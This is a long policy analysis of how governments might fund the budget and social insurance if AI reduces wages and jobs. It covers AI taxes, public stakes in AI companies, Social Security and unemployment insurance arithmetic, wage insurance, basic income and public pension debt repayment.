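Governments can tax data centers and the power they use instead. Ten of the 34 options on Ramzanali's list are taxes or charges on data centers, including their electricity, water, emissions and sales. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a fee on the electricity that large data centers use. The best justification for the fee is that data centers strain the grid and can raise other people's power bills. It would be a poor replacement for wage taxes, because a data center's electricity use is a poor measure of how much its owner earns. Wamhoff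 and colleagues note that the fee could also miss data centers that generate their own power.

### Taxing companies that replace workers

Some proposals would tax displacement by charging companies for layoffs or for each worker they replace with a machine. This is simple when a warehouse installs robots and dismisses hundreds of people. Legislators could tie the tax to the fall in the company's payroll.

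A tax on replacing workers with AI would be harder to apply in most cases. Wamhoff and colleagues give the example of a law firm that buys AI tools and hires fewer new lawyers without dismissing anyone. Companies also lose staff through recessions, mergers and outsourcing, and the tax office would have to separate those losses from the ones caused by AI. A new company that uses AI from the start never replaces anyone, so it would pay no tax and could undercut an older rival that kept its workers.

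American employers have so far cut back on young office workers mainly by not hiring them, so a tax on layoffs would miss most of the reduction. It could even discourage hiring further, because companies would expect to pay the tax if they later dismissed people. Supporters could reply that the tax would at least protect the analyst, who already has a job. It could also slow the most sudden job losses, which do the most damage to local budgets and mortgages.

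Congress could instead list the kinds of work that people can do and tax any company that uses machines to do that work. That would treat old and new companies alike. But legislators would have to agree on the list and keep revising it as work changes. A list written 50 years ago might have included typing up letters.

### Public ownership

The government could also own part of the AI industry, so that public income rises when profits do. Korinek and Lockwood see this as a form of insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares are worth little, but people still earn wages and pay tax on them. If AI replaces many workers and its owners make large profits, the shares make up for some of the lost tax. The government can acquire shares without discouraging investment, as long as investors trust it not to seize more.

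Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would require every AI company that sells more than $200 million a year to hand over 50 percent of its stock as a one-time tax. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a seven-member board, appointed by the president, that would use the fund's votes to influence how the companies behave. Each year Congress could spend 5 percent of the shares' average value on payments to the public and on programs such as housing and education.

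Wamhoff and colleagues put the fund's initial value at about $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for every American. But the bill bars the fund from selling shares, so the money has to come from dividends. If the fund owns half of each company, the other shareholders receive as much as it does, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledges that many of the companies make no profit.

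Investors would call a surprise tax on existing capital expropriation, and they would fear another one. Korinek and Lockwood consider such a tax impractical because of that fear, although in theory it does no damage, since nobody can undo an investment they have already made. Sanders regards the loss of private control as a benefit, because he wants the public to be able to stop AI projects that could cause widespread job losses. But a government that depends on dividends from AI companies may also be slower to regulate them.

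OpenAI has suggested a much smaller public stake. In July 2026, The Irish Times reported early talks about a public ownership deal in *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), and Moon (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* that the idea covered other leading AI companies too. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. Paying out 5 percent of the stake's value each year would give each person about $6. If every company in Sanders's plan gave up 5 percent, the yearly payment would be about $100 per person.

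A government could buy shares on the market, which avoids expropriation but costs money up front. In an April paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the broader economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, but it left open how to fund it. A government that borrowed to buy shares would profit only if the shares earned more than the interest on its debt, and it would lose money in an AI bust.

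Individual accounts would give each person the shares themselves, not just the income from them. Korinek and Lockwood call this Universal Basic Capital, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested "universal capital accounts". No politician could vote the shares or spend the dividends on something else. People could presumably sell their shares, though, and those who needed cash most would probably sell first. A rule against selling would prevent that but make the account less useful in an emergency.

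### What governments have done so far

None of the federal bills described here had become law by the fall of 2026. Roll Call judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, although some Republicans are open to the idea. Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad" (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). President Trump has spoken of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. His administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism exists for doing the same with AI companies, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

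Current tax laws mostly help the data center industry. In 2025, Congress permanently allowed businesses to deduct the cost of equipment immediately, and many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. The main exception is local property tax on data centers, as in Loudoun County.

Other countries are also interested in taxing AI but have trouble deciding what to tax. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks, "What counts as one robot?" European countries already do roughly what Korinek and Lockwood recommend for stage 1, because their VAT applies to consumers' chatbot subscriptions, even if the seller is American.

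### Should governments wait?

Muresianu argues that Congress should not design taxes for an extreme scenario while evidence of disruption is still weak. He compares a tax on AI to a tax meant to slow railroads in the nineteenth century, and he cites Federal Reserve research that partly attributes Europe's slower growth since 2000 to low investment in new technology. ITIF adds that labor's share of income would have to fall enormously before federal revenue shrank in dollars. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues more modestly that a good tax system should stay flexible, because nobody knows whether AI will mainly replace workers or help them.

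Using an economic model of automation, Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell find that this uncertainty makes any fixed policy "unacceptably fragile", whether it slows AI down, like a ban on data centers, or speeds it up, like tax breaks for AI hardware (summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*, 2026). By that standard, keeping the 2025 law is as risky as adopting a token tax.

Delay also does more harm to some policies than to others. Congress could raise the corporate tax rate in a few months. A VAT would need a new collection system and several years of preparation. Shares work as insurance only if the government gets them before everyone knows that AI will be very profitable, because afterward their price will reflect the expected profits.

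Some reforms would be worth making even if AI changed very little. Muresianu favors a VAT that replaces part of the income tax and reduces the deficit, and notes that the United States is the only developed country without one. He would also raise the cap on companies' deductions for training workers. He would weaken or end the rule that charges employers more for unemployment insurance after layoffs, because he thinks it discourages hiring.

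The tax treatment of borrowing may be the best place for a compromise. Wamhoff and colleagues want to limit interest deductions because the deductions favor machines over people. They note that many supporters of immediate deduction for investment also see combining it with interest deductions as a tax shelter. Korinek and Lockwood's ideal tax on rent allows no interest deduction at all. Limiting interest deductions would raise money from debt-financed automation today and make the corporate tax better at reaching monopoly profits if they arrive.

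A tax can also adjust automatically as AI's effects become clearer, as Casar's would by rising with unemployment. But unemployment is a poor signal. The American rate fell over the past year, while young people in exposed jobs continued to lose ground. An ordinary recession would raise unemployment and therefore the tax on AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the layoffs. Labor's share of income more closely tracks the threat to the budget. Legislators would have to measure income net of depreciation, so that a wave of spending on short-lived chips did not raise the tax by itself.

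## Can social insurance be paid for from a shrinking payroll?

Social Security and Medicare's hospital insurance can pay full benefits from a smaller payroll only if the tax rate rises or the money comes from somewhere else. Both will probably run short in the early 2030s even if AI takes no jobs, because the population is aging. Unemployment insurance would do little for highly paid workers who lose their jobs, because it replaces only a small share of a high salary and usually stops after six months.

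### A tax on wages, up to a limit

Employees pay 6.2 percent of their wages to Social Security and 1.45 percent to Medicare's hospital insurance, and employers match both amounts. The Social Security tax applies only to the first $184,500 of a person's pay in 2026. The Medicare tax applies to all wages, and single people pay an extra 0.9 percent on wages above $200,000.

Payroll taxes go into trust funds, each of which can by law pay only for its own benefits. In 2025 these taxes supplied 91 percent of the retirement fund's income, 96 percent of the disability fund's and 87 percent of the hospital fund's, according to the Social Security Administration's *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026). Most of the rest came from interest and from income tax on benefits.

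Social Security pays today's benefits mainly from today's contributions. The $150,000 analyst and her employer pay $18,600 a year into it, enough for about three quarters of an average retiree's benefit. The program also has $2.56 trillion in reserves, which it lent to the Treasury in years when it took in more than it spent. It has been drawing down those reserves since 2021, and used $160 billion of them in 2025.

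General revenue pays about three quarters of the cost of Medicare's coverage for doctors and drugs, and enrollees' premiums pay most of the rest. Officials reset both amounts every year to match spending, so a fall in wages can't empty the fund that pays for this coverage. But it would leave the federal government with the same bill and less revenue to pay it.

### Why it matters who earns the wages

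Social Security taxes wages only up to $184,500, so it can lose money even when total wages stay the same. Suppose ten analysts each take a $10,000 pay cut because AI has made them easier to replace, and their boss, who already earned $500,000, gets a $100,000 raise. Social Security loses $12,400 a year because the boss's raise is above the limit, while Medicare gains $900.

The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) shows that the share of earnings below Social Security's taxable limit fell substantially between 1983 and 2000, to 82.6 percent, and has mostly stayed at or above that level since. Growing inequality therefore affects Social Security and the rest of the federal budget in opposite ways. In Dynan and colleagues' scenarios where the top fifth of households gets all of AI's gains, income tax revenue rises but payroll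 tax revenue falls.

Social Security taxes only the first $184,500 of a worker's annual pay. If AI cuts a senior lawyer's pay from $600,000 to $300,000, Social Security therefore loses nothing, though Medicare's hospital fund loses $11,400 a year. If the lawyer loses the job, Social Security loses about $22,900 a year, the same as when anyone earning $184,500 loses theirs.

### Income falls first and benefits fall later

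A retiree's benefit depends on her average earnings over her best 35 years, adjusted for growth in average wages since she earned them. For people who turn 62 in 2026, the formula pays 90 percent of the first $1,286 of average monthly earnings, 32 percent of the part up to $7,749 and 15 percent of the rest. The thresholds for each new group of retirees rise with average wages. After a retiree turns 62, her benefit rises only with prices.

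If the analyst earned the equivalent of $150,000 for 35 years, she would get about $3,940 a month from Social Security. But if AI replaces her after 20 years and she earns $60,000 for the other 15, her benefit drops 12 percent, to about $3,460. The contributions from her job drop 60 percent, or $11,160 a year, as soon as she changes jobs. Over 15 years Social Security loses about $167,000. It then saves less than $6,000 a year on her pension, so she would have to draw it for 29 years before the program broke even, leaving out interest.

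If AI lowered wages across the country, revenue would likewise fall at once, while the 70 million people already receiving benefits would get as much as before. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the full version of the annual report on the program, gives the relationship that determines the cost. As a share of taxable pay, Social Security costs roughly

(beneficiaries ÷ workers) × (average benefit ÷ average taxable pay)

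Social Security has 38 beneficiaries for every 100 workers, and the average benefit is about 40 percent of average taxable pay, so the program costs about 15.4 percent of payroll. The tax rate is 12.4 percent. If a tenth of workers lost their jobs for good, there would be 42 beneficiaries per 100 workers and the cost would rise to about 17 percent. The decline in births will have a larger effect over the long run, because the resulting aging of the population will by itself raise the ratio to 54 per 100 and the cost to about 20 percent by 2085.

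### When the reserves run out

The Trustees, a board led by the Treasury secretary, publish their best estimates every year.

| Fund | Reserves run out | Benefits that income would then cover |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement and survivors | Late 2032 | 78% |
| Medicare hospital insurance | Spring 2033 | 89% |
| Retirement and disability combined | Summer 2034 | 83% |

The combined figure is hypothetical, because Congress would have to change the law to merge the two funds. The disability fund alone can pay full benefits until at least 2100. None of the funds may borrow, so if Congress did nothing, benefits would fall to what the income could cover.

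The projected date when the combined reserves run out has stayed between 2033 and 2035 in every report for the past 15 years, according to the Social Security Administration (2026). Wage growth has little effect on it. The Trustees expect average wages to grow 1.14 percent a year faster than prices in the long run. If wages grew only 0.53 percent faster, the reserves would still run out in 2034, but the average shortfall over 75 years would rise from 4.42 to 5.61 percent of taxable payroll. In 95 percent of the Social Security Administration's 5,000 simulations, the combined reserves run out between 2032 and 2039.

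That range doesn't cover the kind of change AI might bring. The Trustees assume that pay and benefits will remain a constant share of GDP and that unemployment will average 4.5 percent, or 5.5 percent in their pessimistic case. The simulations draw on past variation in factors such as births, wages and unemployment, and do not randomly vary the share of people in the labor force. The agency warns that the true uncertainty may be larger.

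If a tenth of taxable pay disappeared at the start of 2027, Social Security's combined reserves would run out in early 2032, about two and a half years sooner than projected, and income would then cover about 75 percent of benefits instead of the projected 83 percent, as roughly estimated from the Trustees' figures. If the same loss built up evenly over 15 years, the reserves would run out less than a year sooner than projected. AI would therefore mostly deepen a benefit cut that is already projected.

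AI could also help if it raised wages. Each extra 0.1 percentage point of yearly real wage growth reduces the 75-year shortfall by about 0.19 percent of payroll. If that ratio held, eliminating the shortfall would require real wages to grow about three times as fast as the Trustees expect.

Congress could remove the $184,500 limit on taxable wages. If high earners got no extra benefits in return, this would raise about 2.6 percent of today's taxable payroll, roughly 60 percent of the additional revenue the program needs. But the program would then depend on the full pay of senior lawyers as well as that of analysts, and the tax still wouldn't apply to income that had moved from wages to profits.

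Social insurance could be funded from general revenue, which includes taxes on profits and already helps pay for Medicare's coverage of doctors and drugs. Dynan and colleagues note that ending the payroll tax would also cut the cost of employing people by about 15 percent. They warn that people regard Social Security as something they have earned through work, which has protected it politically, and that large cuts in the payroll tax would weaken that protection. The government would have to keep crediting workers for their earnings, or their future benefits would shrink. People who spend years without work would need credits too.

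### How Germany shares the loss

Germany's public pension system keeps only a month or two of spending in reserve. In 2026, employers and employees each pay 9.3 percent of wages up to €101,400 a year, and the federal government provides roughly a quarter of the system's income from general taxes. The contribution rate goes up when this income falls short.

German pensions follow wages even after people retire. If AI cut everyone's pay by 5 percent, pensions would stop rising within about a year but would not fall, because the law forbids reducing them. German retirees would bear some of the loss much sooner than American retirees would.

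Lost jobs are harder for Germany's pension system to absorb than lower wages. If a tenth of contributors lost their jobs and the rest kept their salaries, average pay would not fall, so pensions would go on rising. Until 2031, the law guarantees a standard pension of 48 percent of average pay, even if the number of contributors falls. Without more federal money, the total contribution rate would have to rise from 18.6 to about 20.7 percent. That would make the remaining workers more expensive to employ just as AI was getting cheaper.

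### Unemployment insurance was built for short layoffs

American employers pay for nearly all of unemployment insurance, through a state tax and a small federal one. The federal tax applies to the first $7,000 of each employee's yearly pay, a limit that Congress last raised in 1983. States must tax at least that much of each employee's pay. Washington State taxes more than $70,000, but California taxes only the minimum, so no employer there pays more than $434 a year per worker in state unemployment tax.

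California's unemployment insurance tax applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, so an employer pays the same for a call-center agent as for a senior lawyer. A general pay cut would cost the state's fund almost nothing, whereas layoffs reduce its income and raise its spending. An analyst who claims the maximum benefit for 26 weeks receives $11,700, which is 27 times the highest possible annual contribution for one worker. The fund ran out of money during the pandemic and has owed the federal government around $20 billion since.

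Unemployment benefits are usually about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap. California's cap is $450 a week, and New York raised its cap to $869 in October 2025.

| Worker | Weekly pay | Benefit in California | Benefit with New York's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center agent, $35,000 | $673 | $337 (50%) | $337 (50%) |
| Analyst, $150,000 | $2,885 | $450 (16%) | $869 (30%) |

Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, but some stop earlier. Florida pays at most $275 a week, normally for 12 weeks.

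Unemployment insurance works reasonably well in a recession, when a worker needs to get by until employers start hiring again. It works much less well when a whole occupation shrinks. Dynan and colleagues point out that these workers may need more than six months to learn new skills and look for work in other industries. Also, if an analyst who earned $150,000 takes a job at $60,000, her benefits end even though her pay has fallen by $90,000 a year.

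Unemployment insurance also misses most of the people whom AI seems to have affected so far. Employers have cut back mainly by not hiring young workers, and graduates who were never hired usually can't claim benefits. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, adds that many eligible workers never apply because the rules confuse them or the application is too complicated.

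Charging employers more after layoffs discourages dismissals, but Muresianu argues that it also makes employers wary of hiring people who are changing careers, because they are a riskier choice. Employers turn instead to independent contractors, who are outside the system. If he is right, the charge makes the analyst less likely to lose her job but makes it harder for her to find another.

Third Way, a center-left think tank, proposes a national minimum unemployment benefit, wider eligibility and automatic extensions when layoffs spike. Higher minimums would help people in states like Florida. The automatic extensions might do little if AI slowly reduces hiring, because layoffs would not spike.

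Longer benefits also have a drawback besides their expense. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that unemployed people search harder and accept lower pay as their benefits near the end. But other research they cite finds that benefits should replace more of people's wages when jobs are scarce. These findings are compatible because searching harder does less good when there are few jobs.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labor unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions already help run unemployment insurance in countries such as Sweden and Denmark, and they could help people apply for benefits. But only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and few of those members are analysts.

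### Losing health insurance with the job

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards regards this as the main obstacle to any long-term support for unemployed people. Edwards (2026) explains that under a federal law called COBRA, people who want to stay on their old plan must pay their former employer's share of the premium as well as their own.

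An average employer plan for a family cost about $27,000 in 2025, and employers paid about three quarters of it. With the 2 percent fee that COBRA allows, an unemployed worker would pay about $2,300 a month to keep that plan, which is more than California's maximum unemployment benefit of $1,950 a month. A single person's plan would cost about $790 a month, or 40 percent of the maximum benefit.

Employer health coverage also gives companies a reason to replace people with AI. The employer's share of a family plan is about $20,000 a year, whatever the worker's salary. That adds 13 percent to the cost of the analyst and more than half to the cost of a call-center agent on $35,000. An employer that replaces a worker with an AI system saves its share of the premium along with the salary and payroll tax.

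Hiring fewer young people raises the cost of insurance for everyone else. Suppose a company insures 20 young employees, who cost $4,000 each, and 80 older ones, who cost $10,000 each. The average cost is $8,800. If the company stops hiring, the average rises toward $10,000, an increase of 14 percent, as the young employees leave or get older.

Dynan and colleagues expect large, permanent job losses to pressure Congress to expand public insurance. Expanding it would take the cost off employers but add to the demands on general revenue.

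### Insuring the wage

Wage insurance compensates people whose new job pays less than their old one. The United States offered it through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for workers who lost their jobs because of international trade. Workers aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Congress let the program lapse, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 can't use it.

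Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers just old enough to qualify with those slightly too young. Eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run, as Dynan and colleagues report. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that the main benefit came from people returning to work sooner, and calculated that the program paid for itself.

Wage insurance doesn't seem to have led many people to settle for bad jobs and stay in them, which is one worry about it. An earlier study by Hyman and other colleagues found that eligible workers earned about as much in the long run as similar workers who weren't eligible.

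But TAA dealt with much smaller losses than the analyst's. It paid at most $10,000 over two years, and only to people whose new job paid less than $50,000. If she moved to a $60,000 job, she would get nothing. Without those limits she would get $45,000 a year, and a colleague who had always earned $60,000 might reasonably object. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a tax on all employed workers could answer this objection, because the payment would then be insurance that everyone had bought.

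In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (fall 2026), Litan estimates the cost of a new kind of protection for workers and argues that the country can afford it. Litan, an economist, has worked on the idea since at least 2001, when he and Lori Kletzer proposed paying displaced workers part of their lost wages for up to two years and subsidizing their health insurance for a few months, regardless of why they were laid off.

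### Did AI cause the layoff?

TAA required the Labor Department to decide whether trade had contributed to a group of workers' layoffs, which was difficult. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) finds that the program failed to reach many of the people it was meant for.

AI would be harder to identify as a cause. Suppose a bank dismisses 200 analysts in a year when it also bought AI tools, lost customers and moved some work to India. Its managers might not know how many of the 200 they would have kept without AI. They might also blame AI to impress investors, or deny its role to avoid bad publicity.

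Dynan and colleagues suggest basing eligibility on other signs of lasting change, such as mass layoffs, shrinking employment in an occupation or a large fall in earnings after a worker finds a new job. A fall in earnings is probably the easiest to check, because employers already report each worker's pay to the state every quarter. An official could see that the analyst's pay fell from $37,500 a quarter to $15,000 without having to determine the cause.

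A broader rule would cost more. RAND's estimate of displaced working hours is equivalent to 1.1 to 1.6 million workers a year. Paying each of them TAA's maximum of $10,000 would cost $11 to $16 billion a year. Americans go through about 20 million layoffs and dismissals a year. If a quarter of those led to the maximum payment, the annual cost would be $50 billion, which is less than 1 percent of federal spending.

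### Does retraining work?

Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue that past programs did little for workers who had to change jobs while raising costs for everyone else. They also warn that a larger safety net could leave millions of workers idle.

Dynan and colleagues cite a review by Katz and others that finds a mixed record for government training overall, but large, lasting earnings gains from programs that prepare people for particular industries where local employers are hiring. These programs screen applicants and combine training in job skills with other support.

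TAA's training also helped those who got it. Hyman compared workers whose applications were assigned, largely by chance, to stricter or more lenient investigators. Those who were approved earned roughly $50,000 more over ten years. The yearly gain had mostly faded by the end of that period, and Hyman suggests this was because technology had changed which skills employers wanted. AI could make new skills obsolete faster, so shorter courses that people can repeat may work better than a new degree.

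As a share of GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of what the average advanced economy spends on training and job services. Private money won't fill that gap. Fortune (2026) describes a $500 million retraining effort led by Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary. Divided among one year's displaced workers, as estimated by RAND, that would be $300 to $450 each.

### Public jobs

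If there were permanently too few jobs, the government could create some. Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose public work instead of benefits, starting by expanding AmeriCorps, the federal service program. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 39 percent preferred guaranteed public jobs as a response to mass automation and 31 percent preferred a universal cash payment.

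Building roads would suit fewer people than it did in the 1930s, because construction now needs more skill and equipment. Dynan and colleagues think caring for children and older people fits better. Some of the work needs little training, and many families will want more care than they can afford.

A million public jobs at $40,000 would cost $40 billion a year in wages. About $6 billion of payroll tax would go to the Social Security and Medicare trust funds, but all of it would come from the federal budget. The jobs could also include health insurance, which would address Edwards's main concern. They would do less for the analyst, who would earn about a quarter of her old salary.

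Dynan and colleagues also consider encouraging older workers to retire earlier, to leave more jobs for others. Fewer people would then pay the payroll tax and more would draw benefits, so Congress would first have to find other money for Social Security.

### Universal basic income

With a universal basic income, nobody has to prove that AI took their job, and graduates who were never hired receive it too. A payment of $15,000 a year is more than the $11,700 the analyst could get from California's unemployment insurance, and it wouldn't stop after 26 weeks.

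Dynan and colleagues put the cost at more than $5 trillion a year. That is about three times what Social Security costs, and nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest.

The government could pay for a basic income by ending existing benefits, but that would hurt many of the people who need help most. The economists Hoynes and Rothstein found that a basic income would send a much larger share of the money to middle-income households and to working-age adults without children or disabilities than current programs do. Retirees would lose too, because a $15,000 basic income is less than two thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit.

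Economists also disagree about how many people would stop working. Studies of smaller cash payments find modest to moderate effects, but Kearney and Mogstad doubt that much can be learned from them about a large, permanent program. Dynan and colleagues reply that a smaller workforce might not be much of a problem if there were permanently too few jobs. But it would be a problem if the payment began while most employers still needed people, because fewer workers would then be paying the taxes that fund it.

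## Are pension funds exposed to falling wages or protected by the shares they own?

A typical American public pension fund is now more exposed to a fall in share prices than to a smaller payroll. A plan that has saved very little depends mostly on payroll. Most young workers own too few shares to make up for the wages lost with a career.

Unlike Social Security, a prefunded plan builds up investments in advance. Its money comes from contributions, which usually depend on pay, and from returns on shares, bonds and property. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, the plan's shares make up for some of the lost contributions, but they gain little if competition forces companies to pass their savings on labor to customers.

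### Who makes up a shortfall?

In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises a pension based on salary and years of service. A teacher might get 2 percent of her final pay for each year she worked, so 60 percent after 30 years. If the plan's investments do badly, the employer has to pay in more. Most state and local government employees have this kind of plan.

Most private-sector workers with a retirement plan have an individual account instead, such as a 401(k). In retirement they live on whatever is in the account, so they bear the loss if their pay or investment returns are lower than expected. Suppose the $150,000 analyst and her employer together save $15,000 a year, and the account earns 5 percent a year after inflation. After 35 years she has about $1.35 million. If AI replaces her after 20 years and she then saves $6,000 a year from a $60,000 job, she has about $1.16 million,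 or 14 percent less. If AI replaces her after only five years, she has about $760,000, or 44 percent less.

Higher returns could make up for this if AI raised company profits. After a job loss in year 20, her account would need to earn a little over 1 percentage point more each year. After a job loss in year 5, it would need about 2.5 points more every year for 30 years.

A government that replaces a clerk with AI also stops adding to her pension. The cost of new benefits therefore falls along with payroll, but the government's debt for pensions already earned does not.

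### Repaying old debts out of payroll

That debt is the gap between the pensions a plan has promised and the money it has. The Center for Retirement Research's *The Funded Status of Public Plans Keeps Improving* puts public employers' required contribution at about 30 percent of payroll. Roughly half pays for benefits that employees are earning now, and the other half repays old shortfalls.

Actuaries, who calculate these contributions, usually spread the repayment as a constant percentage of payroll. Because they expect payroll to grow, the payments start low and rise every year. If the debt is D, the interest rate is r, the payments grow at a rate g and the repayment takes n years, the first payment is

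D × (r − g) / (1 − ((1 + g) / (1 + r))ⁿ)

The interest rate is the return the plan expects on its investments, because the plan can't earn that return on money it doesn't have. Suppose an employer repays a $1 billion shortfall over 20 years at 7 percent, with payments that grow 3 percent a year. The top of the fraction is $40 million and the bottom is about 0.533, so the first payment is $75 million. If payroll is $500 million, the payment is 15 percent of it, about the average for public plans. It stays at 15 percent as long as payroll also grows 3 percent a year.

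If payroll stays flat, the tenth payment is about $98 million, or nearly 20 percent of payroll, and the twentieth is $132 million, or 26 percent.

Most of the early payments are interest, including $70 million of the first $75 million. If the employer took 30 years to repay, the first payment would be only $59 million, and the debt would grow at first. The Kentucky General Assembly requires a 30-year schedule for the debts that most of the state's plans had in 2019.

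A rising percentage is not always bad news. If a government keeps its payroll flat by using AI instead of hiring, it spends $500 million on pay in the tenth year rather than $652 million. Unless the AI is very expensive, it can afford the $98 million, which it would have owed anyway. A government whose payroll is flat because its tax revenue has fallen sharply has no such savings.

The danger is greater when the law fixes the percentage of payroll that employers contribute. According to *Overview of Public Pension Plan Amortization Policies* (2022) from NASRA, the association of state retirement administrators, the law fixes or caps contributions for 37 of 117 plans. An employer that pays 15 percent of a flat $500 million payroll contributes $75 million a year and takes 40 years to repay the debt instead of 20. If payroll drops by a tenth and stays there, the contribution falls to $67.5 million,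 which doesn't cover the interest, so the employer never repays the debt.

### When Kentucky's payroll shrank

Kentucky's main pension plan for state employees, excluding those in dangerous jobs, was losing members when it had only about 14 percent of the money it needed. CIO's *State Contributions Worry Kentucky Trustees Once More* reports that the number of active members fell from 33,696 to about 31,700 in a year, partly because the state outsourced work such as maintenance. The employers' contribution rate was due to rise from 84.43 to 85.03 percent of pay for the 2022 fiscal year, but contributions would still fall by $34 million.

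Agencies had to contribute 85.03 percent of pay to the plan, with 10.10 percent for new benefits and 74.93 percent to repay old debt, according to the plan's actuaries, White and Shaw (2021), in *Impact of House Bill 8 on Contribution Requirements for Participating Employers*. This gave each agency a strong reason to cut staff. An agency that replaced an employee earning $50,000 saved the salary and about $42,500 in pension contributions. The other agencies then had to cover about $37,500 of those contributions, because that part repaid debt.

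An AI system that cost $80,000 a year would therefore have saved the agency money. The state as a whole would have lost $25,000 a year, because it would have saved only the salary and the cost of new benefits, about $55,000.

Kentucky changed the rule in 2021 so that each agency pays a fixed share of the debt bill, based on how much of the plan's 2019 liabilities came from its own current and former employees. In White and Shaw's example, an agency responsible for $20 million of the $19.1 billion total pays about 0.1 percent of the bill, or $1.09 million a year, however many people it employs. The change did not reduce the debt, but an agency can no longer avoid its share by cutting staff.

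### How much payroll growth do plans expect?

Kentucky's old method of setting repayments as a level percentage of payroll is still the most common. In data mostly from 2020, NASRA found that 74 percent of the 80 plans with variable contributions used it and 26 percent used equal dollar payments, as most mortgages do.

Plans that use a percentage of payroll commonly assume that payroll will grow by 2 to 3.25 percent a year. Alaska's board cut its assumption from 2.75 to 2.00 percent in June 2025, according to Gallagher's *Actuarial Valuation Report as of June 30, 2025* (2026). Minnesota PERA (2025), which covers local government employees, lowered its assumption from 3.25 to 3.00 percent in 2020. Washington State's Pension Funding Council, in *Adoption of Long-Term Economic Assumptions* (2025), still assumes that salaries will grow 3.25 percent a year. For its oldest plans, it also assumes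 that membership will grow 1 percent a year.

Alaska also charges employers on the pay of staff hired since 2006, who have individual accounts and will never draw the old pension. Paying off the old pension debt thus depends on the wages of people outside the plan, much as Social Security depends on younger workers.

A lower growth assumption makes the first payments larger and the later ones smaller. The table applies three growth assumptions to the $1 billion debt when payroll actually stays at $500 million.

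| Payroll growth assumed | First payment | Tenth payment | Twentieth payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $75 million (15%) | $98 million (20%) | $132 million (26%) |
| 2 percent | $81 million (16%) | $97 million (19%) | $118 million (24%) |
| None (equal payments) | $94 million (19%) | $94 million (19%) | $94 million (19%) |

Reason Foundation's *How government workforce reductions can impact public pension debt* recommends that plans assume less payroll growth or switch to equal debt payments, because hiring freezes and layoffs make payroll hard to predict. Michigan adopted equal payments for its newest teachers' benefits in 2017, and Arizona did so for all new debt in its public safety plan in 2020.

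The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy objects that equal payments amount to assuming that teacher payroll will not grow for 30 years, which it considers implausible and harmful. But equal payments don't require that assumption, just as a fixed mortgage payment doesn't require a homeowner to assume that her salary will never rise. The stronger objection is that equal payments would raise the first bill in the example by a quarter, and a school district might have to cut teachers now to guard against a fall in payroll that may never come.

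The Conference of Consulting Actuaries (2024), a professional body, accepts both methods. It also allows payments to grow a little more slowly than expected payroll, or in line with the employer's expected revenue. Linking payments to revenue would suit an employer that expects to replace staff with AI, because its tax revenue may not fall with its payroll. The Conference advises against counting on growth in the number of employees, which Washington does for its oldest plans.

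Some economists question whether governments need to repay the debt at all. *The Sustainability of State & Local Pensions* treats it like any other public debt, which a government can carry indefinitely if the debt grows no faster than the economy. With 7 percent interest and 3 percent growth, holding the $1 billion steady relative to the economy would take $40 million a year at first. If AI raised growth to 5 percent and interest stayed the same, $20 million would be enough. This works only if the state can tax the growth, and faster growth would probably raise interest rates too.

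### How much protection do the shares give?

Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026) projects that public plans will have 85.0 percent of the money they need this year, the highest since 2009. The Center for Retirement Research's estimate for fiscal 2025 is lower, at 77.7 percent, partly because the center spreads investment gains over several years. The Hoover Institution (2025) considers such figures too optimistic because plans value their promises as if a return of nearly 7 percent were certain, when comparable market interest rates were 3.83 percent.

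If the plan in the example had 85 percent of what it needed, it would own about $5.7 billion of assets. Public plans keep roughly two fifths of their money in listed shares, which would be about $2.3 billion here. If payroll then fell permanently by a tenth and the contribution rate stayed at 15 percent, the missing contributions would be worth about $100 million today. An extra rise of 4 or 5 percent in the plan's shares would make up for them.

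So the shares protect the average plan well, as long as AI raises share prices in general. But plans gain less from a rising market than one might expect. American shares rose more than 40 percent in the two years to June 2025, while the Center for Retirement Research estimates that public plans' funding improved by only 1.5 percentage points. The plans' returns were only about 15 percent because they also held bonds and real estate. They also paid out more than they took in, and the value of the pensions they had promised grew by 8 percent.

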